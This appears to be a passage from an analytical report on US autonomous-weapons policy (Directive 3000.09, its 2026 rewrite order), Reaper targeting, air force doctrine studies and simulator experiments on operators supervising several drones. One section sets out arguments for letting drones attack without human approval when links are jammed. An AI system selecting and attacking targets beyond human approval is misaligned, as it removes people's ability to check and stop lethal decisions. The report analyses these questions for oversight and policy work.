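The exclusion covers the missile but not the aircraft, because the directive applies to armed platforms that people operate remotely. It also doesn't cover software on the aircraft that helps choose targets. A detector that marks the truck, for example, fits the definition of semi-autonomous, which includes pointing out possible targets, so the rules on testing and displays would apply. An automatic tracker that holds the laser on the truck is harder to classify. It is probably semi-autonomous at most, because the operator has chosen the truck, but the directive doesn't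 define the point at which the tracker's help stops the guidance from being manual. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind the crew, whatever the weapon.

Next, the crew drops a *GPS-guided bomb*, a weapon the directive doesn't mention by name. The exclusion for manual guidance doesn't fit, because nobody guides the bomb by hand after release. Semi-autonomous is the best reading, because people selected the target and loaded its coordinates. If a bus pulls up beside the truck a few seconds after release, the crew can do nothing about it. The directive allows this loss of control because its categories depend on who selected the target.

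Finally, a *drone selects its own target*. Its operator gives it a stretch of road, a time limit and a description of the vehicles to attack, and the software selects and attacks vehicles that match. This drone is an autonomous weapon system. If the operator had 30 seconds to veto each attack, it would be operator-supervised, but it would need the same approvals.

| Case | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review |
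|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper with a laser-guided missile | The crew or commander | Missile excluded; armed aircraft still covered | No |
| Reaper with a GPS-guided bomb | The crew or commander | Semi-autonomous, on the best reading | No |
| Drone that attacks vehicles of a given type | Software | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| The same drone with an operator's veto | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, twice |
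| Drone that shoots down missiles aimed at it, with an operator's veto | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, exempt |

The exemption in the last row covers defending deployed drones against equipment, such as an incoming missile, but not attacking people. An air force that has lost many Reapers might well want a defensive system like this, and it could install one without the senior review.

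The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if it can choose targets for itself in any mode, even a rarely used one. A drone designed to wait for approval in normal flight but choose its own targets if the satellite link fails would need the review, even if the link never failed. A software update that gives an existing Reaper this ability would also need the review.

### Software that is not part of a weapon

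The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft or to systems that are not weapon systems. The same detector could therefore be covered aboard an armed Reaper but not aboard an unarmed drone that passes the truck's position to the Reaper's crew. A program at the air operations centre that ranks targets is probably not covered either, even though it might influence the targeting decision more than anything on the aircraft.

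*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. Just Security similarly warns that a definition built around the individual weapon will become harder to maintain as armed forces connect weapons to shared software. But if everything that contributes to a strike counts as a weapon, the map layer that shows protected sites might need the same tests as a missile, and staff could wait longer for a tool that prevents mistakes. A narrower version could cover only software that ranks, filters or recommends targets.

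### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the vagueness is deliberate, and the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates.

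This argument has some merit, because a single fixed rule would not suit both a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles and a Reaper crew watching a truck. The ship's crew has seconds to respond, and its targets are plainly missiles. The Reaper crew may have hours, but finding out who is in the truck is hard.

The wording also allows people to exercise judgment in advance. A commander who limits a weapon to a certain area and time has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if nobody later looks at the individual target. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control. They would also require that people have enough time and information for every moral decision, but the directive sets no minimum time, no maximum number of aircraft per operator and no limit on false alarms.

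It sets more definite requirements for equipment and training. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status and which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources and get explanations of them. The armed services must certify that operators know what the system can do and how to use judgment when operating it.

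A reviewer could use these rules to object to a screen that shows one pick-up and hides forty other vehicles, because the operator cannot see what the filter discarded. A designer could reply that the operator still selects the target, the display is clear, and auditors can inspect the filter afterwards. Both readings of the rules are reasonable, so the outcome would depend on who reviews the design.

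### Tests and approvals

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both go through verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does its intended job. They must also go through realistic trials that look for unexpected behaviour and include an enemy who adapts, for instance by using decoys. If the software changes later, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. This check matters for a detector because its makers may retrain it on new images many times.

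These requirements are meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. The directive defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what is acceptable.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. If the software labels the farmers' irrigation pipes as rockets, the operator believes it, and the missile hits the truck that the commander approved, the definition can be read two ways. The strike was unintended in that nobody meant to kill farmers, but intended in that the commander and operator meant to hit that truck. A test programme that used the second reading could score the strike as a success, as the crew's first damage assessment would.

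Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The first review examines the design, the risk to people and things that are not targets, and the plans for testing. By the second review, tests and demonstrations must support the claims about the weapon, and lawyers must have finished a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

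Little is known about how the review process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Perhaps nobody had tried to build one that did. Programmes may also have kept their weapons semi-autonomous, a category in which approval is easier. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that they leave the final choice to an operator. Having an operator make that choice keeps such a weapon in the easier category, even if the operator gives it little thought.

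Congress gets more information than the public does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a yearly report to lawmakers on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. A later law, which the policy database AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires that lawmakers also be notified of waivers.

### The order to rewrite the directive

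On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the "Secretary of War", the administration's title for the defense secretary, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

The memorandum gives more detail about adopting AI than about the operator. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for giving national security staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means someone can monitor a system and correct it when needed, which is a much weaker requirement than having someone approve each action. The new directive must respect the chain of command, but the memorandum leaves open whether to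 keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or the senior reviews.

Another clause requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or block its use without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause follows a dispute earlier in the year, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. If suppliers cannot set such limits, restrictions on use depend more on the government's own rules.

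The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and there has been no reliable public report of a new text since then, though one may exist. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must tell Congress of any change within 30 days, so lawmakers could learn of a revision before the public does. The January 2023 text is the latest one known to be public, and it is safest to assume that it remains in force.

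Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected within a week of the order in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or hurried reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or overflights. Such restrictions would seriously hamper the Reaper because it flies from airfields near the operation.

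In his six questions, Gallego also asked about AI that recommends targets, which the directive may not cover. He requested answers by 26 June, and NOTUS reported in mid-June that he had not yet had a reply. His letter describes ways a rushed revision could do harm, but he wrote it before there was a revision to examine. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect them to test whether a missile hits what it is aimed at, but a weaker reason to expect them to test whether a tired operator questions the software, because an operator's failure to do so is harder to see.

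### Congress and the new targeting doctrine

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put parts of the directive into law. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

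For drone strikes, record-keeping may be the most useful requirement. After an attack on the wrong truck, investigators could see what the software flagged, what it left out and what level of confidence it reported. Records of near misses would matter as much, because a count of mistaken strikes alone doesn't show how often people caught the machine's errors in time.

The draft largely follows a bill from two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and does not try to hold automation back. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. NOTUS points out that the committee's text still does not describe what human judgment would look like. The duties also need people to carry them out, and the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test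 office. The Arms Control Association reports that the year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee draft has no legal force until both houses pass it and the president signs it. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

A change in doctrine may reach crews sooner. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Under the existing procedure, a person starts each action (in the loop). Under the new version, AI would reportedly start some steps itself while a person supervises (on the loop).

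The report does not identify the steps. Software could start a search by turning a camera towards a moving truck, or it could build the case for an attack by opening a target file, estimating the damage and sending a recommendation to the commander. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The report's account and the official's statement can both be true, since a person might still approve a strike that software had prepared from the beginning.

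### British, NATO and UN wording

Allied governments use similar phrases. The British rule is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, which quotes a November 2024 Ministry of Defence publication. A related British document refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility.

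"Oversight" sounds weaker than "judgment" because a person can oversee a machine without making the decisions, and "control" sounds stronger than either. But each British phrase depends on the context, as the American one does, and none of the three specifies how long an operator must look at a target. All three sets of rules are based on the same legal duties to attack only lawful targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

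The differences could still matter when allies share a strike. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation from a partner's model with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has to ask a legal officer whose standard applies. Reaper strikes can also mix countries, with one flying the aircraft and another supplying the intelligence. Better wording in one country's directive would not settle whose standard applies.

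Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, jointly supported "meaningful human control". The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In July, before the convention's November 2026 review conference, Just Security found that the talks had not achieved their main goals, partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Any new treaty would bind only the states that accept it, and if it defined autonomous weapons by who selects the target, it would mostly not apply to the present Reaper.

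### The Reaper's replacement

The reported loss of 24 Reapers in the war with Iran made a replacement more urgent, since the Air Force can no longer order new ones. Novelly reports that the Air Force responded by speeding up work on the Massed Modular Aircraft.

The programme aims for many aircraft that carry interchangeable equipment and are cheap enough that losing some is tolerable. At the target price of $10 million each, 24 replacement airframes would cost $240 million, excluding cameras, radars and lasers. That exclusion matters for targeting because the crew depends on sensors to tell rockets from irrigation pipes. Programme managers under pressure to keep the aircraft expendable could be tempted to save money on sensors.

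The Air Force also wants one operator to control several of these aircraft with a mouse and keyboard. The operator would set routes and tasks, and the autopilot would do the continuous flying. This goal mainly concerns flying and doesn't specify who searches the video or selects the target. If an operator selected every target, the new aircraft would be semi-autonomous under the 2023 directive, whether the operator controlled one or five. Any limit on the number of aircraft per operator would have to come from elsewhere, such as fan-out, the measure of how many vehicles one person can manage.

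The price and the number of aircraft per operator remain goals until a contract sets them. The directive already requires realistic tests, a display that trained operators understand, certified training, a legal review and, if the aircraft selects its own targets, the two senior reviews. If one operator is to control several aircraft, a useful contract requirement would specify what happens when two aircraft find possible targets at once, including how long the second may wait and who takes it over.

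Wider plans for drones are at a similar stage. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for uncrewed forces is due to begin operating by October 2027. Congress still has to authorise the headquarters, and opening it on time would not show that one person can safely run five armed aircraft.

Even when a rule is binding, compliance with it is not evidence of how well people will do the job. In the earlier calculation, 16% of accepted objects were real targets when the reviewer copied the software, and 63% were when the reviewer judged independently. Both reviewers could have the same display and training certificate and comply with the directive. To tell them apart, evaluators would need to run a trial in which the software is sometimes wrong and count how often each reviewer notices.

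## Air force studies based on doctrine and scenarios

Many air force studies of the operator's role involve no such trial. Researchers read doctrine, interview colleagues or imagine a mission, then reason about what people should do as aircraft take on more of the work. This method can show that a plan depends on a particular person or radio link, but not how often that person would catch a mistake.

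### The Australian paper

In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) of the Australian Defence Force asks whether an air force can trust AI to make a command decision. Visser reviewed public doctrine, programme announcements and open research, then described three imagined missions. No operators took part in the study.

Visser defines autonomy as carrying out tasks towards a commander's intent with minimal input and no further guidance. A pilot who has lost radio contact is autonomous in this sense, just as a machine can be.

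The paper has three categories. *Command autonomy* is software that supports a commander, for instance by proposing courses of action when the commander can't reach headquarters. A person keeps the authority because somebody has to answer for the result. *Functional lethal autonomy* covers machines that carry out parts of an attack. One example is Sky Sentinel, an air defence system in Ukraine that finds and tracks drones and works out how to hit them. The last category, *the human in the loop*, concerns the person's place in the decision process, so it overlaps with the other two.

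Visser gives four reasons for keeping a person involved. Sensors can collect data automatically, but deciding what matters most depends on politics, personalities and the wider war. Intent is also human, since instruments can measure what an aircraft can do but not whether anyone should want to strike. Visser adds that some human control of the aircraft preserves judgement in fast, high-stakes situations. Finally, people's unpredictable reactions, which Visser calls "micro-doses of chaos", may create openings against a better-equipped enemy.

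The reason about priorities seems the best of the four, because a commander often knows things that no sensor can detect. The reason about intent mostly concerns who ought to decide, and is not evidence that people decide better. The reason about control is nearly circular, because it justifies keeping a person in the loop by the need to preserve that person's decisions. Fast situations also leave people the least time to make those decisions. Unpredictability may surprise an enemy, but rules of engagement exist partly to make crews predictable towards civilians. The reason about unpredictability can at least be tested, and Visser proposes exercises that set operators against AI planners to see where the operators decide differently.

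The three scenarios divide the work as follows.

| Scenario | Tasks for the machine | Tasks for people |
|---|---|---|
| Strike with failing communications: two crewed F-35A fighters attack a hardened site | The jets combine sensor data; their cruise missiles adjust route and aim point after release | The pilots weigh fuel, threats and the risk to civilians, change their approach and decide to fire |
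| Crewed and uncrewed aircraft together: F-35As and MQ-28A Ghost Bat drones attack air defences | The drones hold formation, search for and classify threats, recommend a new formation and make small manoeuvres | The mission commander checks the recommendation, sets limits and keeps authority over weapons |
| Surveillance leading to a strike: an MQ-4C Triton drone and a crewed MC-55A Peregrine watch hostile ships | The Triton reorders its own sensor tasks; the Peregrine merges data and tags ships for attention | The mission commander checks the new priorities, asks whether more information is needed and decides whether to seek a strike |

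In the first scenario, the pilots lose contact with headquarters, but because they are aboard the aircraft, they can still see their instruments and call off the attack. The same jamming would also cut a Reaper off from its pilot. The scenario therefore supports giving crews authority when communications fail, but does not address what a drone should do without its crew.

The third is closest to a Reaper's usual work, but it fits poorly with Visser's first reason. When a Triton turns its sensors from one ship to another, it sets the priority for the next few minutes. The commander can correct that choice only if the display also shows which ships have moved down the list.

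In all three scenarios the software works and the people have time to think. Visser wrote them to illustrate an arrangement in which AI does not make decisions, so they were unlikely to end any other way. The Forge's *Striking Blind* also imagines an Australian future, but a darker one. Its fictional targeting system, MANDELA, reduces the risk to troops and civilians, but its operators cannot see how its algorithms work, testers struggle to validate it, and the operators become conditioned to it. Neither source shows how likely its events are. *Striking Blind* is probably more useful to a designer because it describes faults to design against.

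### One crew for each aircraft

Visser doesn't say how many drones one crew should control. *Refocusing Reapers*, by Barnes, an Air Force major in a drone attack group, mentions the question only in passing. The article draws on experience and published sources to argue for changes in how Reaper crews train. Barnes describes an Air Force plan split between a few expensive drones, each with its own crew in the "traditional 1:1" ratio, and AI-equipped drones that team with fighters. Barnes does not test whether that ratio is necessary.

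The article does raise doubts about what a full crew contributes. Barnes writes that years of hunting terrorists left crews "prone to taking direction blindly" from outside intelligence staff and strike coordinators. If this is right, giving each aircraft its own crew does not guarantee an independent check on the target. Barnes also reports that much of the force struggled to accept automatic checklists and automatic take-off and landing. Crews may have relied too readily on outside staff while being too wary of automation, but the article has no survey or error counts to support either claim.

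Barnes's remedy is to make the pilot in command responsible for the mission and to train crews to find, fix and track targets themselves. For a sudden crisis, Barnes would also divide the work by time, with one group flying the aircraft to the region while a second plans the surveillance and a third rehearses attacks in simulators and stays on call. The third group resembles the reserve crew that a pilot controlling five drones would need when one drone finds a target.

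Hetherington (2021), a US Air Force drone pilot, is more optimistic about one person managing several aircraft. *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence*, Hetherington's master's thesis at the US Army's staff college, compares the operator to a joint terminal attack controller, who already directs several aircraft and clears each one to fire. The comparison leaves out the pilot of each crewed aircraft, who keeps it safe and can question a doubtful target. An operator with five drones would have the controller's job plus any part of the pilots' jobs that the software could not do.

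### Four types of autonomous aircraft

Hetherington wrote down an opinion, reviewed the literature, listed the strengths and weaknesses of four types of aircraft, and interviewed four staff officers who worked on AI, communications or future air power. The officers knew the subject well but were unlikely to question whether the military should pursue it.

Hetherington ranked four types of weapon from 1 (best) to 4 for the opening phase of a war with China in about 2035. One type is a loitering munition, which circles an area for hours and dives onto a radar when it detects one. Two others are semi-autonomous aircraft, one with a person in the loop and one with a person on the loop. The remaining type is a reusable aircraft that selects and attacks targets without a person.

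| Criterion | Loitering munition | Person on the loop | Person in the loop | Fully autonomous aircraft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flexibility | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Available by 2035 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Use early in the war | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Use with allies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low need for support | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Low risk to friendly forces and civilians | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Surprise | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
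| **Total (lowest is best)** | **12** | **17** | **20** | **21** |

The munition has the best total, but the totals give every row the same weight, so surprise counts as much as the risk of killing the wrong people. The aircraft with a person in the loop would tie with the munition only if the casualty row counted five times as much as any other. Some commanders might accept that weighting and others would not, and adding up ranks cannot show which weighting is right. Ranks also don't show the size of differences, since a small difference in casualties and a huge one both appear as one place.

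The scenario also favours the munition because an air defence radar can be detected by its transmissions, whereas a pick-up carrying rockets looks like any other pick-up. Hetherington recognises this and prefers semi-autonomous aircraft when valid targets are harder to tell from invalid ones. Hetherington also calls the likely damage from a munition that picks the wrong target small and acceptable in a large war. This is a moral judgement that the interviews and rankings do not establish.

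The thesis also warns that software that finds targets faster leaves a person on the loop less time to notice an error.

### Drones as wingmen

Much current planning puts the drone's human controller in a nearby fighter. Moscioni (2025), a former US Navy pilot, reviews the history of American drone programmes in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. The paper uses a division of labour from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which people may set the strategy, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while the drone handles the details of manoeuvre.

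Some experimental evidence supports letting the drone control its own manoeuvres. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. Moscioni points out that both sides flew the same type of aircraft and that the pilot, wearing a virtual reality headset, felt none of the forces of a real turn.

The case for leaving target selection with people rests largely on what air forces are buying, such as the F-47, a crewed fighter that the US Air Force announced in March 2025. But these purchases show what air forces want, which may differ from what would work best. Official expectations have also changed. In 2015 the US Navy secretary said the F-35 would almost certainly be the Navy's last crewed strike fighter.

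In *Beyond the buzzwords*, Joyce (2025), also of the Australian Defence Force, expects fully autonomous combat aircraft in about the 2040s. Joyce notes that self-driving cars took 43 years to get from a Japanese laboratory to taxis in Arizona, but one comparison with another industry is weak evidence for a date. More usefully for this report, Joyce distinguishes the Reaper, which is remotely controlled, from the new wingmen, which fly with much less help under a supervising mission commander.

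### What the authors assumed

Visser, Hetherington, Moscioni and Joyce all expect machines to do most of the flying and much of the searching, and want people to make most decisions to attack, although Hetherington would allow exceptions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, because they rely on similar doctrine and military experience.

Some of the conclusions were also there from the start. Visser set out to study how AI can work with an operator and left replacing the operator outside the paper's focus. In the opening summary, Moscioni sets out to argue for the wingman role. Hetherington began with the view that people should control most lethal decisions but that a drone should be able to attack listed targets if it lost its link. The thesis still supports both positions and adds a preference for munitions. Hetherington at least recorded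 the starting opinion, so readers can see how much it changed during the research.

### The case for attacking without approval

The best argument for delegating more targeting decisions to the drone is that an enemy can jam the link between a Reaper and its crew. Nobody can then approve an attack, so if the rules require approval, the drone may not attack. An enemy who knows this can disarm a whole fleet by jamming it, and a missile battery that a drone has already found can keep shooting at crewed aircraft.

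Three specialists writing in Aerospace America rule out remote piloting in air combat because even a brief break in the link could make a mission fail, but they still expect a person to approve each release of an air-to-air missile. That person could give approval from a nearby fighter, over a short link that is harder to jam. A drone whose only crew is connected by satellite could not receive approval while that link was broken.

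The need for speed strengthens the argument for autonomy even when the link works. Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions* describes an official plan for aircraft that, by 2047, could assess a situation and act within microseconds or nanoseconds. Thirtyacre notes that losing sight of the opponent for a moment in a dogfight can mean defeat. Firing faster would save little time in a Reaper strike, because most of the time is spent identifying the target.

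More robust communications would reduce the need for delegation. Barnes argues that thousands of cheap satellites in low orbit are harder to jam than the few large ones that used to carry the traffic. Officers whom Hetherington interviewed suggested using Reapers as relays and letting a nearby crewed aircraft take control. Air University's *Operationalizing the Drone Effect and Integrating Remotely Piloted Aircraft* describes a Reaper upgrade with jam-resistant GPS, which helps the aircraft navigate but does not restore a lost link to the crew.

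Suppose, for illustration, that the link fails in 20 of 100 planned attacks and relays restore it in 15 of those. Allowing the drone to attack without human approval would then matter in only five attacks. Commanders could still badly want that option if those five were against the best-defended targets.

The argument also depends on the drone's sensors working while its communications fail, and Visser lists both conditions as assumptions. A capable enemy would probably attack both the sensors and the communications. Hetherington warns that GPS jammers and decoys could mislead a loitering munition, and *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) describes a Chinese strategy of hiding real signals and injecting false ones. Losing communications would also cut the drone off from its crew, the people most likely to suspect such deception.

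An air force can let a drone search for targets without letting it attack them. Breaking Defense (2022) reports on a workshop that gave participants an "autonomy menu" for a war in the Taiwan Strait. At the low end, a drone recognises a particular missile system and alerts a person. At the high end, it flies 200 nautical miles, finds its own way around obstacles, looks for the system and returns to report, leaving the attack to someone else. This option would help little against a launcher that moves before the drone returns.

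### Orders given before take-off

Supporters of delegation can reply that people keep control by giving orders in advance. Visser largely takes this view, writing that a human ultimately pilots a lethal machine through either programming or direct input. But if programming is enough, every armed machine is under human control, and the term no longer distinguishes good arrangements from bad ones. A better test is how much of the decision people can complete before the aircraft leaves.

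Staff can finish most of the targeting work for a fixed target before launch. Hetherington originally proposed that a drone without a link could attack known hostile targets from a stored priority list. Staff could identify a command bunker, estimate the harm to civilians and approve the attack days earlier. The drone would then act much like the cruise missiles in Visser's first scenario. But the order cannot include later news, such as a ceasefire or families sheltering in the bunker. Hetherington lists the difficulty of changing a fully autonomous aircraft's task after launch as a weakness, but notes that an aircraft that accepts no new instructions is also harder for an enemy to hijack.

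A mobile radar leaves more for the drone to decide. People can specify the type of radar, but they do not know where it will be, so they cannot check beforehand whether it will be beside a hospital. They could limit the attack to an area without homes and make the permission expire after an hour. Tighter limits reduce the chance of a mistake but let more radars escape.

Hetherington suggests regulating autonomous aircraft with existing air defence orders, which give a unit varying amounts of discretion. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at anything positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as friendly. These settings suit airspace with few civilians. On a road, "weapons free" would expose almost every car to attack, and "weapons tight" would leave the hardest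 part of the job, identifying the target, to the drone.

Hayhurst and her colleagues set three conditions for meaningful control: a commander needs to understand how the targeting system works, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice of target. Training can meet the first condition before take-off, but the commander's understanding of the situation starts to go out of date at launch. The commander also cannot scrutinise the choice of a target that the drone has yet to find.

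Orders given during the flight can be more up to date. In a US Air Force vignette about 2035, which Hetherington summarises, a group of drones loses its satellite link and an F-35 takes control by laser. The drones receive orders to destroy the remaining enemy bombers. If the laser link fails too, they are to shoot down cruise missiles fully autonomously. That fallback is easier to justify than most because a cruise missile has nobody aboard and is plainly a weapon.

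The pick-up on the road is at the other extreme. An order could specify a white truck with two men and long objects in the back, on a certain stretch of road after dark, but the farmers with their irrigation pipes would fit that description just as well as the men with the rockets.

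## Experiments on one operator supervising several aircraft

Hetherington's comparison of a drone operator with a ground controller who directs several aircraft was only an analogy. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also run simulator experiments in which each person supervises several drones, and recorded what went wrong. Their estimates of how many aircraft one person can supervise range from one to about a hundred, mostly because they gave people very different tasks.

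### Early estimates

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compiles the simulator studies of the time and lists the most vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each. It also gives estimates of how much of the routing and of the mission decisions the software handled. In every study, software did the basic flying. The table shows a selection of these studies.

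| Simulated vehicles | Routing | Mission decisions | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Small reconnaissance drones | Person | Person | 1 |
| The same, with help in navigating | Software, with approval | Person | 2 |
| Vehicles searching for targets | Software, with approval or a veto | Software, with approval | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Software, with approval | Software offers a few options or suggests one | 5 |
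| Munitions that search a wide area | Software | Software, with approval or a veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software | Software, with approval | 12 |

One operator could supervise more vehicles as software took over more of the work. The missiles are a poor guide to the Reaper, though, because they fly fast and do not return, which leaves little time or fuel for anything beyond a change of target. The comparison is also rough because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, and the original researchers generally relied on expert observers to judge whether an operator was coping.

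Cummings and two other colleagues replaced that judgement with a measure that penalised fuel use, missed targets and delays from slow decisions. They predicted that results on this measure would be best with two to four armed drones per person and much worse beyond about five. An air force may therefore do better to give each person fewer aircraft than the most they can handle.

### Approval or veto

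The best-known early experiment on this question came from Ruff, Narayanan and Draper in 2002. People searched for targets with up to four simulated vehicles. They either worked manually, used software that needed their approval to carry out each proposal, or had a limited time to veto a proposal before the software carried it out. The researchers also varied the software's accuracy. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, requiring approval produced the best performance, the highest ratings for situation awareness and the most trust.

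Cummings and Mitchell got a contrary result. The version of their software with the 30-second veto lost the least capacity to waiting. But this version fired only when a drone was armed, at its assigned target and inside its time window, and a computer can check these conditions more reliably than a person. Requiring the operator's approval would mostly have added work. The researchers also measured delays and did not count how often operators vetoed attacks they should have stopped.

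The two results are compatible if a veto saves time when the software is right and approval helps when it may be wrong. On a Reaper, a veto might be enough when the software checks that the missile is armed and in range. The case for approval is much stronger when the software judges whether the long objects in the pick-up are rockets, because it could easily be wrong.

In another simulation that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, however, operators of armed drones grew used to accepting plans that were usually correct. They then attacked more objects that were not targets when the level of automation was higher.

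### When several aircraft need help at once

The delays that Cummings and Mitchell recorded help explain how overload develops. Each person ran two 30-minute sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with thirteen. On average, drones waited 82 seconds while the operator worked out a solution and sent it, 35 seconds while queued behind another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed the problem. During this last kind of wait, a drone might circle a target that the operator had forgotten to attack, or fly into a threat area.

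The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else, so the operator had time to help but didn't realise that a drone needed it. More changes of plan lengthened both the queues and the unnoticed delays, so operators also appeared idle more often in busy sessions.

Operators probably spent some of the 82 seconds remembering what the drone had been doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this switching time separately, because mouse clicks show when an operator selects a drone but not when the operator understands its situation. A Reaper crew could need a lot of time to switch. A sensor operator who returns to watching the pick-up after five minutes on another aircraft has to find out whether the same two men are still in it.

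Experienced military operators have similar trouble. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a series of experiments in Israel with reservists and other operators who had years of practice. Five of them first monitored only the drones' health, such as engine readings and communications. With a paper checklist, monitoring five drones exhausted them in less than an hour, and they took 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault. After the researchers redesigned the display, an operator could monitor about 15 drones. In one version, operators felt they were losing control when the seventeenth was added.

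Looking through the cameras was much harder. Ten operators tried to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones. Each scenario lasted four minutes and contained eight events, no two at the same time. Seven of the ten gave up before the end.

Yet the same ten operators did better with two drones than with one when both drones followed the same vehicle. They kept the target locked 42% of the time, compared with 31% with a single drone. The second drone positioned itself automatically, so the operator had only one camera to control. Many operators used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up without being told to.

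In a later experiment, all the drones watched one building. An operator with three drones and software tools missed 3% of the vehicles that left, while a team of three without the tools missed 1%. The team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the lone operator. It also took 13 minutes to settle into the task, compared with three and a half for the lone operator. With four drones, lone operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds.

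What the cameras show therefore seems to matter as much as how many there are. A single sensor operator might be able to manage two Reapers over one compound but not two over unrelated compounds. Porat and colleagues did not test this exact comparison, and their three-drone task also covered a wider area.

Giving operators more explanation can make overload worse. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed 26 students recordings of small search drones that explained their own changes of behaviour. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then changed the display to give a detailed explanation only when the software's confidence was low. This demands less of the operator's attention, but when the software assigns high confidence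 to a wrong decision, the operator gets less of the information that might expose the mistake.

### Calling a play

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have looked for a way to avoid fixing the amount of automation in advance. They borrowed the "play" from team sports, where a captain calls a rehearsed move and the players work out their own parts. A drone operator might call "watch this compound", and the software would choose two aircraft, plan their routes and point their cameras. The operator could then take over one of the cameras.

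Porat and colleagues describe a test of this approach by Calhoun and colleagues, whose interface let pilots switch between four modes during a mission, from manual control to plays. The results were promising, and the pilots asked for more flexibility, such as the ability to use several modes within one task.

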